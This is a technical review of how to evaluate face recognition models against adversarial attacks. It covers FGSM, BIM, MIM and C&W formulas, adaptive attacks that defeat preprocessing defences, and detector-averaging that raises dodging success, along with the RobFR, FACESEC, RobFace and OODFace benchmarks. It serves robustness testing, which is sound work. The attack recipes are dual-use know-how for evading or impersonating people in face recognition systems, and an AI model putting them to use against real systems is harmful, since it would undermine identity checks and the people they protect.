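The standard attacks all use the gradient ∇D, which shows how the squared distance D between the two embeddings changes with each pixel value of the attacker's image. The formulas below are for dodging. For impersonation, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

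**FGSM** spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇D(x, r))

The sign function returns +1 or −1 for each value, so every value moves by ε. Under ℓ2, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, which puts larger changes where they have more effect. FGSM is fast and useful for checking that the code works, but it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

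**BIM** takes T smaller steps of size α:

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇D(x_t, r)) )

The clip function moves any value outside the budget back to the edge. Yang and colleagues set the step size α to 1.5·ε/T. With a budget of 8 levels and 20 steps, each step is 0.6 levels, so the steps could cover 12 levels in total. The attack can therefore reach the edge of the budget and still have steps left to adjust the perturbation.

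**PGD** uses the same update but starts from a random point within the budget. A tester can repeat it from several starting points and keep the best result. Yang and colleagues found that PGD and BIM performed similarly and ran only BIM.

**MIM** adds momentum, so that each step also depends on earlier gradients:

g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇D(x_t, r) / ‖∇D(x_t, r)‖₁

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(g_(t+1)) )

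Dividing by the sum of absolute values puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale. Yang and colleagues set μ to 1, so earlier gradients keep their full weight. Momentum makes the altered image more likely to fool other models, so MIM is mainly a transfer attack. In Yang and colleagues' white-box tests on undefended models, MIM needed slightly larger changes than BIM.

**The C&W attack**, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest change that succeeds, without a budget fixed in advance. The original version used a classifier's logits, which Yang and colleagues replaced with the distance to the threshold:

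minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(d₀ − D(x′, r), 0)

Here d₀ is the threshold as a squared distance, and c determines how much weight the attack gives to crossing it. For impersonation, the second term becomes max(D(x′, r) − d₀, 0). The attacker minimises the sum with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value, and finds c by binary search. The gradient that Adam follows depends on the side of the threshold:

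- Before the threshold: 2(x′ − x) − c·∇D(x′, r)
- Past the threshold: 2(x′ − x)

Past the threshold, only the first term remains, and it pulls the image back towards the original. The attack therefore settles close to the threshold with the smallest change it can find. These images are of little use for judging any other threshold, since a slightly looser one may restore the match. A BIM attack keeps increasing the distance until its last step, so the tester can score the same images at several thresholds.

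C&W was the strongest attack in RobFR, though Yang and colleagues used it only under ℓ2 because it works poorly under ℓ∞. They ran it for 100 steps, and BIM and MIM for 20. In a new test, it is safer to keep doubling the number of steps until the results stop changing. The true minimum perturbation for a pair is no larger than the change made by any successful attack, so the best estimate is the smallest change that succeeded. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded.

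### Three ways to measure the result

The attack success rate at a fixed budget is the easiest measure to understand. Yang and colleagues compute it as

success rate = pairs that the model judges wrongly after the attack ÷ all attacked pairs

This formula also counts pairs that the model got wrong before the attack. For a model with 99.6% clean accuracy, the effect is negligible. But one of RobFR's adversarially trained models has a clean accuracy of 91.3%, so attacks on it have an average "success rate" of 8.7% at a budget of zero. A tester can exclude such pairs, but then different models are tested on different sets. Restricting the comparison to pairs that every model classifies correctly avoids both problems, though it removes the hardest pairs.

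Testing at a single budget can also hide real differences. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested a MIM transfer attack at several budgets and measured how much less successful it was when the system aligned and cropped each face.

| Budget (levels) | Success on whole photographs | Points lost after alignment | Underlying change in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 | 0.037 |
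| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 | 0.028 |

The change in cosine similarity is nearly the same at all three budgets, but the loss in percentage points is much larger at the middle one. At 8 levels few attacks succeeded to begin with, and at 32 the attack was so strong that most attempts still succeeded. A white-box test at 8 levels would have a similar problem. RobFR's undefended models have median minimum perturbations below 2 levels under BIM, so the attack's success rate would probably be close to 100% on nearly all of them.

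The median minimum perturbation removes the need to choose a budget. For each pair, Yang and colleagues raise the budget until the attack succeeds, then narrow the range by binary search. If an attack fails at 1 level and succeeds at 2, they try 1.5, then 1.75 if that fails. After ten halvings, the remaining range is about a thousandth of a level. The median over all pairs is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

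The median does not measure how easily the weakest pairs can be attacked. Suppose every pair needs a perturbation of 2 levels on model A, while on model B 40% of pairs need 0.5 levels and the rest need 5. Model B has the higher median, but with a budget of 1 level an attacker succeeds on 40% of its pairs and on none of model A's.

A curve of attack success against perturbation budget shows both facts. Plotting it requires no further attacks, because the tester only counts, for each budget, the pairs with a smaller minimum perturbation. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) recommend such curves because they found that the ranking of models can change with the attack settings. If two curves cross, neither model is more robust at every budget.

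### How a weak attack flatters a defence

RobFR includes three defences that transform the image before the model processes it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer levels, and random resizing and padding changes the size and position of the face. JPEG compression appears to make attacks harder. With it, the median perturbation for BIM dodging attacks under ℓ∞ is 2.77 levels, about two thirds larger than the 1.66 levels for the undefended softmax model on IResNet50.

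The C&W median for the same defence is 0.75, but that is an ℓ2 value, so it can't be compared directly with 2.77. A fair comparison uses only ℓ2 values. The table gives the medians for dodging as root-mean-square changes in levels.

| Defence | FGSM | BIM | MIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax loss, IResNet50) | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| JPEG compression | 2.46 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
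| Bit-depth reduction | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 4.50 | 2.05 | 2.28 | 1.86 |

The JPEG defence raises the median by 62% under BIM but slightly lowers it under C&W. C&W also ran for five times as many steps as BIM, so these results do not show whether the difference came from the better method or the longer run. Either way, JPEG helped under BIM because the attack was weak.

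Yang and colleagues don't name the model they applied the defences to, and the first row is the right baseline only if it was the softmax model. The best evidence that it was is the results table in *Face Robustness Benchmark*, which lists the three defences directly below a model called "IR" that has the same figures as the softmax model. The conclusion about JPEG doesn't depend on which model they used. Under BIM, the medians for all 15 undefended models run from 0.58 to 0.91, and JPEG's 1.36 is above that range. Under C&W, they run from 0.54 to 0.85, which puts JPEG's 0.75 well inside the range.

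Bit-depth reduction barely helps under ℓ2, even against BIM. Random resizing and padding keeps most of its advantage against C&W, but how much it helps depends heavily on the attack. For impersonation, its median is 7.6 times the undefended median under FGSM (8.01 versus 1.05) and 2.8 times under C&W (2.02 versus 0.71). Even the smaller figure may be too favourable, because Yang and colleagues do not describe any attempt to average out the randomness.

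### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient an attacker uses poorly predicts how the model's output changes. Attacks that follow this gradient fail, even though small changes that fool the model still exist. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction both round numbers, and a rounded value stays constant until it jumps to the next step, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. With random resizing, the gradient for one size and position may be wrong for the next. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests image classifiers that read voting ballots, notes that researchers have often tested defences only with FGSM and PGD, and that adaptive attacks later broke them.

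In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Two techniques cover most of the transformations that face recognition systems use:

- **Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** runs the real defence on the image but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. For JPEG, the attacker can simply pretend that the compressed image equals the original.
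- **Expectation over transformation (EOT)** averages the gradient over many random draws of the defence, so the attacker finds a change that works for most of them.

*Keep It Real* (2025) applies such attacks to image classifiers that compress their input with a neural network. One compression model, Hyperprior, did well when the attacker calculated gradients through it, but failed against BPDA. Another, CRDR, remained fairly robust under every attack, and attacks using its true gradients were usually about as effective as those using approximations. Compression can therefore do more than mask gradients, but only an adaptive test can show whether it does.

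Rosberg and colleagues' defence still needs this test. They blurred each image before it reached the ArcFace model, and leakage at a FAR of 0.001% dropped almost to zero. But the attackers did not know about the blur, and the researchers leave adaptive attackers to future work. Blurring has a well-behaved gradient, so an attacker could include the blur when computing the attack and concentrate on coarse patterns that survive it.

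A tester can also check the gradients directly. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, first checks that gradients are neither close to zero nor extremely large. It then compares them with measured changes in the loss. For face recognition, the same check moves the image a small distance η in a random direction v and back, and calculates

slope = ( D(x + ηv, r) − D(x − ηv, r) ) / 2η

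This slope should agree with the one that the gradient predicts. If it doesn't, white-box results from that gradient are unreliable.

Attack results can reveal masking too. An attack's success rate should not fall as its budget grows, because every image allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports such a fall for one of its models. BIM should succeed more often than FGSM, and a white-box attack more often than a transfer attack. With an unlimited budget, impersonation should always succeed, since the attacker could turn the image into the victim's reference photograph.

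In RobFR's JPEG results, MIM needs a smaller change to the image than BIM does, although BIM is stronger on every undefended model. This is probably because JPEG makes the gradient at each step noisy, and MIM's momentum reduces that noise by averaging gradients over several steps.

### Preprocessing between the photograph and the model

Unlike the attacker in RobFR, someone who uploads a photograph does not control how the system detects, crops and resizes the face. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured how much this preprocessing affects dodging. They used 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, seven face detectors, four interpolation methods for resizing, and three attacks (MIM and the privacy tools LowKey and TIP-IM). The attacker always had the target's ArcFace model, so only the preprocessing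 could differ between attacker and target. They set a separate threshold for each configuration at a FAR of 5%, which is very loose. The same images would evade a stricter system more often.

When the attacker and the system used the same detector, at least 99% of attacks succeeded. The table shows LowKey's results when the detectors differed.

| Attacker's detector | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses Centerface | System uses RetinaFace |
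|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 94% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Centerface | 58% | 22% | 100% | 53% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 93% | 100% |

MTCNN and RetinaFace crop faces in similar ways, so attacks designed for one work almost as well with the other. Centerface crops differently, and attacks designed for it work poorly with the other two. But the overlap between crops explained only about 15% of the variation in how much these attacks weakened.

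Some of the variation in success probably comes from the thresholds. LowKey images designed for MTCNN had an average cosine similarity to the original of 0.39 on the OpenCV system and 0.56 on one that used the Dlib detector. The perturbation therefore lowered similarity less on the Dlib system, yet 96% of attacks succeeded there, compared with 66% on the OpenCV system.

The interpolation method made little difference, except that MIM attacks using nearest-neighbour resizing hardly worked, leaving the similarity between 0.87 and 0.99. They also failed when the system resized images the same way, so the cause was probably the attack itself rather than a mismatch in resizing methods.

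In these tests, the system reused each face's position from the unaltered photograph. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on the altered photographs, the detected region shifted slightly. This shift alone raised LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30, even though the attacker and the system used the same detector. An attacker can prepare for such differences by averaging over several detectors and image sizes during the attack. Doing so raised the success rate of LowKey images designed mainly for MTCNN from 66% to 90% on the OpenCV system.

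Croft and colleagues used photographs that were already aligned, whereas Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the effect of alignment, using a MIM transfer attack computed on whole photographs. When the system detected, aligned and cropped each face, dodging success fell from 54.8% to 24.4%, with a threshold calibrated for each case. In a breakdown on 300 photographs, changing the positions at which the system samples the image accounted for 26.6 of the 30.9 points lost, and cropping for 4.7. The perturbation was so closely tuned to one sampling grid that moving the grid by half an output pixel lowered success by up to 55.5 points. Including the alignment step in the attack raised success on this system to 74.6%. The 24.4% figure therefore reflected an attacker who had prepared for the wrong system, and a tester should not count it as robustness of the recognition model.

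### A checklist for published claims

- **Models:** Check whether the compared models share training data and, in a comparison of losses, a backbone.
- **Pairs:** Look for the number of pairs, the choice of reference photograph and the treatment of pairs that the model misjudged before the attack.
- **Threshold:** Find the rule behind it and its numerical value. If the authors claim a certain FAR, they should have measured it with the same preprocessing as in the attack.
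- **Measure:** Confirm that the rate counts successful attacks on the recognition model, with separate figures for dodging and impersonation.
- **Budget:** Note the norm, the scale and the image to which the budget applies. Be wary of a comparison in which most success rates are close to 0% or 100%.
- **Attack strength:** Disregard a claim of robustness that rests on FGSM alone. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists too few iterations, a poor step size and the wrong loss function as common reasons why a defence looks stronger than it is.
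- **Defences:** Ask whether the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it, with BPDA for rounding or compression and EOT for randomness.
- **Gradients:** Look for a check against measured slopes, or at least for evidence that success rises with the budget and that iterative attacks beat FGSM.
- **Preprocessing:** For a claim about a complete system, the authors should have run detection, alignment and any liveness check on the altered photograph. If the attack failed, check whether the attacker had prepared for those steps.

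## Choosing among the existing benchmarks

Four published benchmarks already supply models, image pairs and code for much of this work. RobFR (Yang and colleagues) attacks models with small pixel changes. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on printed glasses, stickers and masks. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) presents RobFace, a fixed set of altered images that any system can process. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests changes that don't involve an attacker, such as noise, fog and ageing.

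| | RobFR | FACESEC | RobFace | OODFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Yang and colleagues | Tong and colleagues | Zhang and Sun | Kang and colleagues |
| Year | 2020–21 | 2021 | 2025 | 2024 |
| Models | 15 standard, 9 defended, 2 commercial | 5 | 9 | 19 standard, 10 defended, 3 commercial |
| Losses | Triplet, softmax, SphereFace, AM-Softmax, CosFace, ArcFace | Triplet, ArcFace | Triplet, ArcFace, AM-Softmax, MV-Softmax, CurricularFace, AdaCos | RobFR's six, AdaFace, ElasticFace, two extensions of ArcFace |
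| Backbones | 10, from MobileNet to IResNet50 | VGGFace, InceptionResNet, IResNet18, 50 and 101 | 9, all different | RobFR's 10, IResNet100, a vision transformer |
| Attacks or changes | FGSM, BIM, MIM, C&W; transfer attacks | PGD; glasses, stickers, masks | 8 kinds of prepared change | 20 corruptions, 10 changes of appearance; no attacks |
| Datasets | LFW, YTF, CFP-FP, MegaFace | LFW, part of VGGFace2 | Five, including LFW and CFP-FP | LFW, CFP-FP, YTF |
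| Does the loss vary alone? | Yes, on IResNet50 | No | No | Yes, on IResNet50 |
| Does the backbone vary alone? | Yes, with CosFace | Only in depth, with ArcFace | Only in two small groups | Yes, with CosFace |

### RobFR's two controlled series

Four of RobFR's 15 models with standard training were already publicly available. They differ in several ways at once, so a difference in robustness between two of them can't be attributed to a single factor. The other eleven form two series, one comparing backbones and one comparing losses. The angles in the table are converted from each model's LFW threshold.

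| Group | Loss | Backbone | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Triplet (FaceNet) | InceptionResNet | 27.9 | 99.2% | 65.1° |
| Public | SphereFace | Sphere20 | 28.1 | 98.2% | 69.5° |
| Public | CosFace | Sphere20 | 22.7 | 98.7% | 75.7° |
| Public | ArcFace | IR-SE50 | 43.8 | 99.5% | 73.5° |
| Backbone series | CosFace | MobileFaceNet | 1.2 | 99.5% | 77.8° |
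| Backbone series | CosFace | MobileNet | 3.8 | 99.4% | 80.9° |
| Backbone series | CosFace | MobileNetV2 | 2.9 | 99.3% | 76.9° |
| Backbone series | CosFace | ShuffleNetV1 | 1.5 | 99.5% | 79.0° |
| Backbone series | CosFace | ShuffleNetV2 | 1.8 | 99.2% | 77.1° |
| Backbone series | CosFace | ResNet50 | 40.3 | 99.7% | 79.0° |
| Loss series | Softmax | IResNet50 | 43.6 | 99.6% | 70.0° |
| Loss series | SphereFace | IResNet50 | 43.6 | 99.6% | 68.8° |
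| Loss series | AM-Softmax | IResNet50 | 43.6 | 99.2% | 62.7° |
| Loss series | CosFace | IResNet50 | 43.6 | 99.7% | 77.1° |
| Loss series | ArcFace | IResNet50 | 43.6 | 99.7% | 73.9° |

The CosFace model on IResNet50 belongs to both series, which gives seven backbones with the same loss. Five of them have fewer than 4 million parameters and two have more than 40 million. The small networks also use different building blocks from the large ones, so the series cannot be used to separate the effect of size from the effect of design.

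The thresholds span 14 degrees in the loss series but only 4 degrees across the seven backbones, so threshold differences can distort the comparison of losses far more than the comparison of backbones.

RobFR has only one model for each combination, so the only way to judge how much its results would vary if training were repeated is to compare the AM-Softmax and CosFace models, which share a formula. The difference in robustness between them gives a rough idea of how much training settings and chance matter. If ArcFace and CosFace differ by no more than this, the difference is weak evidence about the losses.

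Three of the nine defended models transform the input, and the other six use adversarial training. The models behind the two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent, are unknown, so Yang and colleagues could only test these services with images computed on four surrogate models. For transfer attacks between the 15 standard models, each model serves in turn as the surrogate for the rest.

RobFR uses three datasets besides LFW. YTF consists of 5,000 pairs of YouTube videos, and the benchmark takes one middle frame from each video. CFP-FP pairs frontal photographs with profiles. The benchmark also draws 6,000 random pairs from MegaFace, a collection of about a million images. According to Yang and colleagues, the overall conclusions are similar on all four datasets.

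### RobFace, a fixed set of test images

A white-box test needs the system's gradients and a new search for every image. In Zhang and Sun's experiments, PGD took about an hour and a half on average for one system and one kind of change. RobFace does the search once, in advance. A tester then runs the system on the finished images and measures the share of altered pairs it judges correctly. RobFace covers eight kinds of change: pixel changes under an ℓ2 budget, pixel changes under an ℓ∞ budget, glasses, face masks, lighting, radial distortion, age and pose.

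To generate the images, Zhang and Sun drew 6,000 pairs from LFW, CFP-FP and AgeDB-30, a test set for recognition across ages. For each pair, their algorithm took 100 gradient steps on a single system, an iResNet backbone trained with ArcFace. Each step altered one of the two faces a little more and computed

(2y − 1) · s

where s is the similarity between the two embeddings, and y is 1 for the same person and 0 for different people. A lower value is closer to a wrong decision. The algorithm kept an image whenever it reached a new low, so the collection runs from changes that hardly affect the similarity to changes that affect it strongly. For glasses covering at most 5% of the picture, this produced about 600,000 candidates.

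A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best selections found so far, then reduced the candidates to a usable number. It searched for a subset on which five systems' scores correlated with their accuracy under PGD. It also favoured images that fooled many systems and subsets on which the systems' scores differed widely. For glasses, 2,334 images remained.

Both steps proved necessary. In the glasses test, the correlation with PGD across all nine systems was 0.90. It fell to 0.19 when Zhang and Sun replaced the gradient steps with random changes, and to 0.54 when they dropped the two extra selection criteria. Without those criteria, the selection fitted the five tuning systems perfectly but ranked the other four almost backwards, with a correlation of −0.83.

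Across the eight kinds of change, the correlation with PGD ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for masks, lighting, age and pose. It was 0.92 for ℓ∞ changes and 0.97 for ℓ2 changes. These figures include the five systems that guided the selection. For the remaining systems, the average correlation was 0.95. Zhang and Sun count three of these, although there should be four, since they tested nine in total. With four systems, two unrelated sets of scores would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, and with three systems about one time in five. The result held across several kinds of change, which makes chance less likely, but the same few systems produced it each time.

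Zhang and Sun report a speed-up of more than 200 times. Their timings for the nine systems show an average speed-up of about 140 times over PGD, ranging from 50 to 430 for individual systems. The average over CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness from a network's local Lipschitz constant, is about 220. A test that took hours with either method takes about 40 seconds. For a new kind of change, generating the candidates takes nearly eight hours and selecting from them takes about two more.

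RobFace is of little use for comparing losses. No two of its nine systems share a backbone, so a difference between the ArcFace system and any other could come from the loss, the backbone or both. Three systems use MV-Softmax and two use AM-Softmax, which allows a rough comparison of backbones within each group.

The images were made using gradients from one ArcFace system, so they are close to a white-box attack on that system but a transfer attack on every other. The selection step can correct for this difference only on average. A new model that resembles the ArcFace system may therefore score worse than an equally robust model with a different design.

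Developers may also be tempted to train on a fixed set. When Zhang and Sun fine-tuned one system on the published images, its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98, but it scored only 0.52 on a new selection made with another random seed. Nearly half of the gain was therefore specific to the published images. An evaluator can guard against this by keeping the seed secret.

### OODFace and natural changes

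"OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning images unlike those a model saw in training. Kang and colleagues apply 20 corruptions, including fog, blur, noise and partial occlusion, and 10 changes in appearance, such as age, expression, head pose and make-up. Each comes in five strengths. Simple image operations produce most of the corruptions, and generative models produce the changes in appearance.

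The benchmark repeats both of RobFR's controlled series. Mean accuracy over the 20 corruptions of LFW ranges from 90.7% for SphereFace to 93.9% for CosFace in the loss series, and from 87.5% for MobileNet to 93.9% for IResNet50 among the seven CosFace backbones. The AM-Softmax model uses the same loss formula as CosFace but scores 93.0%, a gap of 0.9 percentage points, or almost a third of the range between losses.

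AdaFace has the highest average of all 19 models, at 95.2%. Kang and colleagues credit its adaptive margin, but the lead cannot be attributed to the loss because AdaFace is not part of the controlled loss series. The public ArcFace checkpoint is only 0.04 points behind AdaFace, while the ArcFace model in the controlled series scores 93.3%. The gap between the two ArcFace models is therefore much larger than the gap between AdaFace and the public checkpoint.

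Kang and colleagues also tested seven adversarially trained models, whose average accuracy on the corrupted images ranged from 73.9% to 82.8%, well below that of the standard models in the loss series. Part of this gap exists because adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images. The table compares two ArcFace models, one with standard training and one trained on PGD attacks.

| Change to the LFW images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
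|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 87.1% |
| JPEG compression | 99.3% | 86.7% |
| Defocus blur | 89.1% | 79.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Random occlusion | 95.2% | 68.8% |
| Changed contrast | 89.2% | 59.5% |
| Fog | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Average of all 20 corruptions | 93.3% | 76.5% |

On average, the standard model loses 6.4 points under corruption and the adversarially trained model loses 10.6. A few corruptions account for most of the extra loss. JPEG compression hardly affects the adversarially trained model, and under defocus blur it loses fewer points than the standard model. In fog, however, it does only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

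The commercial services from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent failed differently, returning no result for 20% to 35% of the corrupted samples, often because they detected no face. Tencent's service was right on 96.7% of the samples it accepted, but on only 78.6% of all samples. The open models did not have this problem because Kang and colleagues aligned the faces before corrupting them.

### Why resistance to blur or ageing is not resistance to attack

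A corruption test measures a model's accuracy on images altered without regard to the model. An attack test searches for the worst change within a perturbation budget. A model can do well on a corruption test and still fail an attack test, because harmful changes may be very rare yet easy to find by following the gradient.

A model can judge most face pairs correctly under heavy random noise and still be fooled by a much smaller adversarial perturbation. OODFace adds Gaussian noise at five strengths, with standard deviations from 20 to 97 levels out of 255. Averaged over those strengths, the standard ArcFace model on IResNet50 judges 87% of pairs correctly. In RobFR, the median perturbation needed for a dodging attack on the same model is only 1.72 levels.

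Training sets often contain photographs of the same person at different ages, so a model can learn to ignore the visible effects of ageing. Standard training does not teach it to ignore the patterns that an attacker computes.

Rankings also differ between adversarial and non-adversarial tests. MobileFaceNet, with 1.2 million parameters, slightly outperforms ResNet50 on OODFace's corruptions (91.5% against 91.2%), but lightweight networks generally do worse than large ones under RobFR's attacks. In RobFace, the AttentionNet-based system is among the most robust to pose changes and the least robust to adversarial glasses.

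### Newer comparisons

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) still uses RobFR's models, testing a new attack on two adversarially trained ones, ArcFace and CosFace on IResNet50. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (Li and Shao, 2025) compares four backbones trained with CosFace, much as RobFR does. Li and Shao's white-box attacks succeed on more than 99% of pairs against every model, so only their transfer results can distinguish the backbones.

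*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that every ArcFace model except GhostFaceNet completely withstood its attack, and suggests that the loss is the reason. It attributes GhostFaceNet's failure to a lower learning capacity, which is a property of the backbone. The models without ArcFace differ from the ArcFace models in both backbone and training method, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss.

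### Matching the benchmark to the question

RobFR is the best starting point among the four for studying how a loss or backbone affects robustness to attack, since it combines controlled series of models with white-box attacks. The main drawback of its age is that it includes no AdaFace model or vision transformer. OODFace includes both but does not test them under attack. A tester can fill this gap for AdaFace by adding it to RobFR's code, ideally after training it with an IResNet50 backbone on the same data and with the same settings as the comparison models.

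FACESEC suits questions about objects an attacker could wear. OODFace suits an operator concerned about poor cameras, bad weather or old reference photographs, and it can also measure how much a defence reduces accuracy under such conditions.

RobFace is most useful to a developer who releases many versions of one system, or to an evaluator without access to the weights. A sudden drop in the score is a good reason to investigate. A high score is weaker evidence of robustness, because nobody has searched for images that would fool that particular system. Anyone who has the weights should therefore also run a white-box attack.

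## Comparing losses and backbones when the attacker has the model

RobFR's two controlled series allow a fairer comparison of losses and backbones than its four public models do, partly because Yang and colleagues trained all eleven controlled models on the same large collection of celebrity photographs, MS-Celeb-1M.

### Results for the 15 models

The table gives the median minimum perturbation on LFW under BIM with an ℓ∞ budget, in levels out of 255.

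| Group | Loss | Backbone | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Triplet (FaceNet) | InceptionResNet | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| Public | SphereFace | Sphere20 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| Public | CosFace | Sphere20 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Public | ArcFace | IR-SE50 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| Loss series | Softmax | IResNet50 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Loss series | SphereFace | IResNet50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Loss series | AM-Softmax | IResNet50 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
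| Loss series | ArcFace | IResNet50 | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| Both series | CosFace | IResNet50 | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| Backbone series | CosFace | ResNet50 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Backbone series | CosFace | MobileFaceNet | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| Backbone series | CosFace | ShuffleNetV1 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Backbone series | CosFace | ShuffleNetV2 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| Backbone series | CosFace | MobileNet | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| Backbone series | CosFace | MobileNetV2 | 1.17 | 0.91 |

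None of these models is robust, whatever its loss or backbone. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 2 levels, less than 1% of the range, succeeds on more than half of the pairs against every model, in both dodging and impersonation. Against seven of the models, impersonation on the median pair takes a change of less than 1 level.

Dodging takes a larger change than impersonation on every model except FaceNet. Yang and colleagues report that impersonation is harder, but their white-box medians don't support this. The thresholds probably explain the pattern. If the embeddings of two strangers start out perpendicular, they are only 9 to 27 degrees outside the threshold in these models, while two photographs of the same person are often further inside it than that.

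The top-ranked model depends on the strength of the attack. Under FGSM, the weaker attack, the ResNet50 model has the highest dodging median of all 15 models, at 2.64 levels, but under BIM it ranks fourth.

### Five losses on one backbone

The next table sorts the five IResNet50 models by threshold. The last column adds the two medians.

| Loss | Threshold | Dodging | Impersonation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
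| CosFace | 77.1° | 1.78 | 1.09 | 2.87 |
| ArcFace | 73.9° | 1.72 | 1.25 | 2.97 |
| Softmax | 70.0° | 1.66 | 1.41 | 3.07 |
| SphereFace | 68.8° | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| AM-Softmax | 62.7° | 1.41 | 0.92 | 2.33 |

The five models rank in the same order by how loose their thresholds are and by how hard they are to dodge. Two unrelated rankings of five models would match exactly only once in 120 times. The differences in threshold alone could explain why some models are harder to dodge than others.

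Impersonation results should follow the reverse order, and they do for CosFace, ArcFace and softmax. SphereFace only ties with ArcFace, although its threshold is five degrees stricter. AM-Softmax contradicts the pattern, with the strictest threshold but the lowest resistance to impersonation.

Of the five losses, plain softmax, the only one without a margin, resists impersonation best under every attack and both norms. Under BIM with an ℓ∞ budget, it has the highest impersonation median of all 15 models. Replacing the softmax model with the CosFace model, with each at its best LFW threshold, would reduce the change an impersonator needs by 23% but make dodging 7% harder.

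Adding the two medians removes much of the threshold's influence. In the linear estimate of the minimum perturbation, dodging takes (τ − φ_same)/S and impersonation takes (φ_diff − τ)/S. Here τ is the threshold, S is the sensitivity, and φ_same and φ_diff are the typical angles between two photographs of the same person and of different people. The sum is

(φ_diff − φ_same) / S

which no longer contains τ. It measures how far apart the model places matching and non-matching pairs, relative to how fast an attacker can turn an embedding. A defender still needs the separate figures, because the sum can hide a weakness against one attack.

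Without AM-Softmax, the sums range only from 2.75 to 3.07, and even this may overstate the effect of the loss, because the threshold cancels exactly only if the embedding turns equally fast in both attacks. For the ArcFace model, starting angles of 40 degrees for matching pairs and 90 degrees for strangers would mean that the embedding turns about 20 degrees per level in dodging and 13 in impersonation. At those rates, loosening the threshold from 70 to 77 degrees would lower the sum by about 0.2 levels, as much as the whole difference between softmax and CosFace.

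### Is the backbone more important than the loss?

Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture is "a more critical factor for robustness than loss functions". This can be checked against their results for the seven CosFace models. IResNet50 resists both attacks best, followed by ResNet50. The models' thresholds are too similar to explain the ranking. MobileNet has the loosest threshold, which should help against dodging, but it has the second-lowest dodging median.

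The table compares the range of medians within each series, with the difference between the highest and lowest in brackets.

| | Five losses | Losses without AM-Softmax | Seven backbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | 1.41–1.78 (0.37) | 1.50–1.78 (0.28) | 1.17–1.78 (0.61) |
| Impersonation | 0.92–1.41 (0.49) | 1.09–1.41 (0.32) | 0.77–1.09 (0.32) |
| Sum | 2.33–3.07 (0.74) | 2.75–3.07 (0.32) | 2.05–2.87 (0.82) |

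The conclusion holds for dodging, but for impersonation the losses differ more than the backbones do, and leaving out AM-Softmax only makes the two ranges equal. A range tends to grow with the number of models, which favours the backbones here, but standard deviations give the same result. For impersonation, they are 0.19 across the five losses, 0.13 without AM-Softmax and 0.12 across the backbones.

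The sums support the paper's conclusion more clearly if AM-Softmax is an unusual case. Without it, the difference between backbones is more than twice the difference between losses. This suggests that much of the apparent effect of the loss on impersonation comes from the thresholds.

It is also unclear which loss Yang and colleagues used for the other six backbones. The 2021 version of their paper gives CosFace, but the first version, *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition*, gives softmax. If softmax is correct, the comparison should use the softmax IResNet50 model, at 1.66 and 1.41. The backbones would then range from 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation, a wider range than the losses, and Yang and colleagues' conclusion would hold for both attacks.

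The results table that ShawnXYang published with the code lists the softmax IResNet50 model directly below the other six backbones, which suggests that those six were also trained with softmax. However, their thresholds fit CosFace better, ranging from 76.9 to 80.9 degrees, compared with 77.1 for the CosFace IResNet50 model and 70.0 for the softmax one. Dodging also requires a change 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as impersonation does on the six backbones, compared with 1.6 times on the CosFace IResNet50 model and 1.2 times on the softmax one. CosFace therefore seems more likely, but anyone who relies on the backbone series should check the released models.

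### AM-Softmax as a control

AM-Softmax and CosFace use the same formula, but under BIM, the AM-Softmax model on IResNet50 has a median 21% lower than the CosFace model's for dodging and 16% lower for impersonation.

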